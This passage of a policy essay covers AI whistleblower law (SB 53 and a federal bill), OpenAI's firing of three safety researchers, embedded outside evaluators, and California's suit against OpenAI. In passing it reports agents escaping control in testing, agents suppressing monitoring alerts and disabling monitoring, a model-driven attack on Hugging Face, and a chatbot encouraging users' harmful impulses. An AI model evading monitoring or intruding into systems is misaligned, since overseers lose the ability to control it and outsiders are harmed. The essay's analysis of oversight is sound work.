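SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting danger. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, sets three conditions for this protection. The employee's job must involve assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. And the employee must report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company who has authority over the employee or the power to investigate.

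If a researcher who tests whether models can help with biological weapons finds that managers have ignored an alarming result, this act protects the researcher for telling the attorney general. It does not protect a product engineer who hears about the same result, because testing is not the engineer's job. Nor does it protect the researcher for reporting that the chatbot encourages delusions in a few users, unless the company has also broken the act. California's general whistleblowing law may help in such cases, but mainly when the employee reports a breach of the law. Britain's whistleblowing law is broader, since it covers workers in any job and dangers to a single person.

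Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, give the person who used it monthly updates on the investigation, and brief officers and directors every quarter. These requirements address two weaknesses in the NHS, where many staff never hear what happened to their reports and boards depend on executives to tell them bad news. As under British law, the company does not have to agree with the concern.

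Federal protection for AI workers who raise concerns has so far depended on general laws, such as those on securities fraud. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in May 2025, would cover staff who report a dangerous security weakness or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to the public. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, and employers could not use contracts to remove these rights. Contracts have been an obstacle at OpenAI, which until May 2024 told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. If the bill has not passed by January 2027, when a new Congress meets, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

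### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered the dismissals on 2 October and mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation. A week later, OpenAI publicly defended its decision. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both accounts.

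OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. The researchers replied in a letter to the company's safety oversight groups. Korbak said OpenAI had told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, the nonprofit it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

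Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers and said it did so because of how they handled information. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke the policies and whether their safety work was the real reason. OpenAI has not published the policies, described the information or said what harm the disclosures did, so outsiders cannot settle either point. Both sides could be partly right, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule to make a product safer.

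Someone applying Reason's decision tree would first examine OpenAI's rule. A company that asks a researcher to brief an outside investigator needs to tell the researcher what they can share. If OpenAI did that and the three people it dismissed ignored the rule, they committed a violation, and dismissal might be defensible after a warning. If the policy was vague, or managers had tolerated similar conversations before, OpenAI dismissed people for a problem it had helped to create. An independent person with access to the investigation file could determine which of these happened without publishing anything confidential.

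The researchers feared that the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety, a claim OpenAI answered in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). They could be right even if OpenAI's account of the facts is correct. Colleagues don't know exactly what was forbidden, so their safest course is to tell evaluators less than the rules allow, though nobody has measured whether they do.

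SB 53 would probably not have protected the conversations with METR, because the law's list of recipients does not include private nonprofits. It would protect any earlier warning one of the researchers gave a manager about a catastrophic risk, if the company fired them for it. As more safety review moves to outside evaluators, the law does not protect staff who take a technical concern to the people best placed to understand it.

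### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". Anthropic explained that it wants to answer publicly for its decisions but can't publish all the information behind them, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. It compared the evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. A bank cannot send its examiners away, but Anthropic's arrangement depends on its own commitments and on a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

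OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements in more detail.

| Evaluator | Access and subject | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with company equipment and internal tools, assessing risks from Anthropic's models | Its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto but can require METR to redact in part |
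| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert human control and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards success | Its own findings, subject to redaction and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Staff on site for six weeks, checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Its own findings, on the same basis |
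| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee level" access, but that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026) makes the same criticism in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, but welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them. Mowshowitz is less sure about Goodfire, whose role looks like contract work. OpenAI had reportedly considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

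Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule protects OpenAI from one employee's mistake or grudge, but it also gives OpenAI control over what the public hears, and asking OpenAI to confirm a statement may reveal who made it. In England, the law protects what witnesses tell the healthcare safety investigator, HSSIB, and the hospital cannot decide whether HSSIB uses it. An engineer who wants to report that a manager overruled a warning therefore has much more reason to be careful with Apollo than a nurse has with HSSIB.

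EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale warned the restrictions could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. But Apollo secured the right to explain such restrictions publicly, so readers should at least be able to tell an inconclusive result from a reassuring one.

Outside evaluators can publish unwelcome conclusions if their agreement with the company allows it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended on the missing material. Anthropic's other evaluators have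 less access and weaker rights to publish.

Even with full access, these evaluators could not work like hospital inspectors, who can compare a ward with an agreed standard of care. Cotra (2026), who helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody yet has a settled method of measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that an auditor could verify. An evaluator's judgement is therefore closer to a second medical opinion than to an inspection, and readers need to see the evidence behind it.

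### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, the same day OpenAI announced its embedded evaluators. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs, monitoring its experiments poorly and misleading the public about its safety practices. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The two figures may be based on different definitions of losing control. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta called the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". No court has ruled on any of these claims.

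OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He also said OpenAI had taken steps since July, including publishing detailed reports and strengthening its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The first part of that reply resembles the substitution test, because it suggests that a similar company would have had the same trouble. The test is a good defence for a nurse, who cannot redesign the ward, but a weaker one for a company that can redesign its tests. An American appeals court rejected a similar defence in 1932, when it held the owners of two tugboats liable for lacking working radios that would have warned of a storm. Few tugboats carried them, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be careless. That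 was a negligence case, whereas California relies on laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so the 1932 case is useful for its reasoning, not for predicting the result.

The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its commercial company. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, or $5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million users who had read a misleading promise. The court orders may matter more than the penalties, because they could require safeguards that companies only have to describe under SB 53.

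### No licence and no duty to tell each person harmed

Medical licensing both disciplines doctors and protects them, and AI has no real counterpart to either check. Engineers and managers at AI companies, like other software staff, need no licence, so no professional body can investigate or ban someone who hides a dangerous result. A dismissed doctor can point to a regulator's decision to take no action, and a doctor told to conceal an injury can refuse because of a professional duty to be honest. The three researchers at OpenAI have no such body to clear them or find against them.

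This difference is smaller for managers than for engineers, because NHS executives don't need a licence either and England's barring scheme is not yet in force. Licensing engineers the way doctors are licensed would be premature, because a licensing board has to know what competent practice looks like and, as Cotra points out, there are no settled methods yet. It would be easier to ban people for dishonesty, such as falsifying a safety test, because judging that doesn't require an agreed method of testing.

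AI companies also have no routine duty to tell people when a model has harmed them. Data breach laws require some notices, and the incident laws require reports to governments, but OpenAI did not have to contact the users whose harmful impulses ChatGPT encouraged in April 2025. A hospital usually knows which patient received the wrong drug, but these users would have been harder to identify. OpenAI would have had to search hundreds of millions of private conversations and guess which answers had hurt someone, and many users would have objected.

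The problem is much easier when a model breaks into a computer system. Hugging Face could determine that the attackers had reached five customer datasets, and Anthropic contacted every organisation its models had entered. If companies were required to tell the owner of any system that their models enter without permission, they would have to do little more than Anthropic did voluntarily.

### Whether lawsuits make internal reviews less frank

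Boone reports that the complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own October statement that agents used inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Lawyers at other AI companies could reasonably conclude from this that their companies should publish less and keep engineers from writing frankly. Some companies already have lawyers commission their investigations so that the results may stay confidential, but this doesn't always work. In 2020 an American court ordered Capital One to hand over a security firm's report on a data breach, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

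Experience in medicine suggests that suing an institution discourages candour less than penalising individuals does. At the University of Michigan, staff kept reporting more incidents after the hospital began admitting errors and paying compensation in its own name. The nurses and doctors who kept quiet feared mostly for their own jobs, reputations and licences. California has sued two organisations and no employees, so an engineer at OpenAI probably has more to fear from a dismissal like Korbak's than from the suit. The company's lawyers worry more about the suit, and they influence what the company writes down.

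Medicine's main answer to that second problem is legal privilege, which keeps certain material out of court, such as the analyses that American hospitals send to patient safety organisations. In 2017 Florida's supreme court ruled that a hospital could not use this privilege to withhold incident reports that state law required it to keep. Without such a limit, hospitals could hide a compulsory report by sending a copy to a safety organisation.

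Nobody has shown that the privilege makes patients safer. It had been available for almost ten years by October 2018, yet hospitals failed to record about half of the injuries that the US health department's inspector general later examined in patients discharged that month. Recording might have been worse without the privilege, but it doesn't help when staff don't regard an injury as harm. It may also keep injured people from learning what the hospital knows.

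A narrow legal privilege might suit AI companies better than hospitals, because computers record so much of what happens there. A law could protect what employees tell an approved investigator and the investigator's analysis, while leaving logs, transcripts, test results and managers' emails available to courts. A company could lose the protection if it failed to report the incident on time. The protection should belong to the employee as well as the company, because an engineer still has good reason to say nothing if the employer can use their statements against them, even if a court can't.
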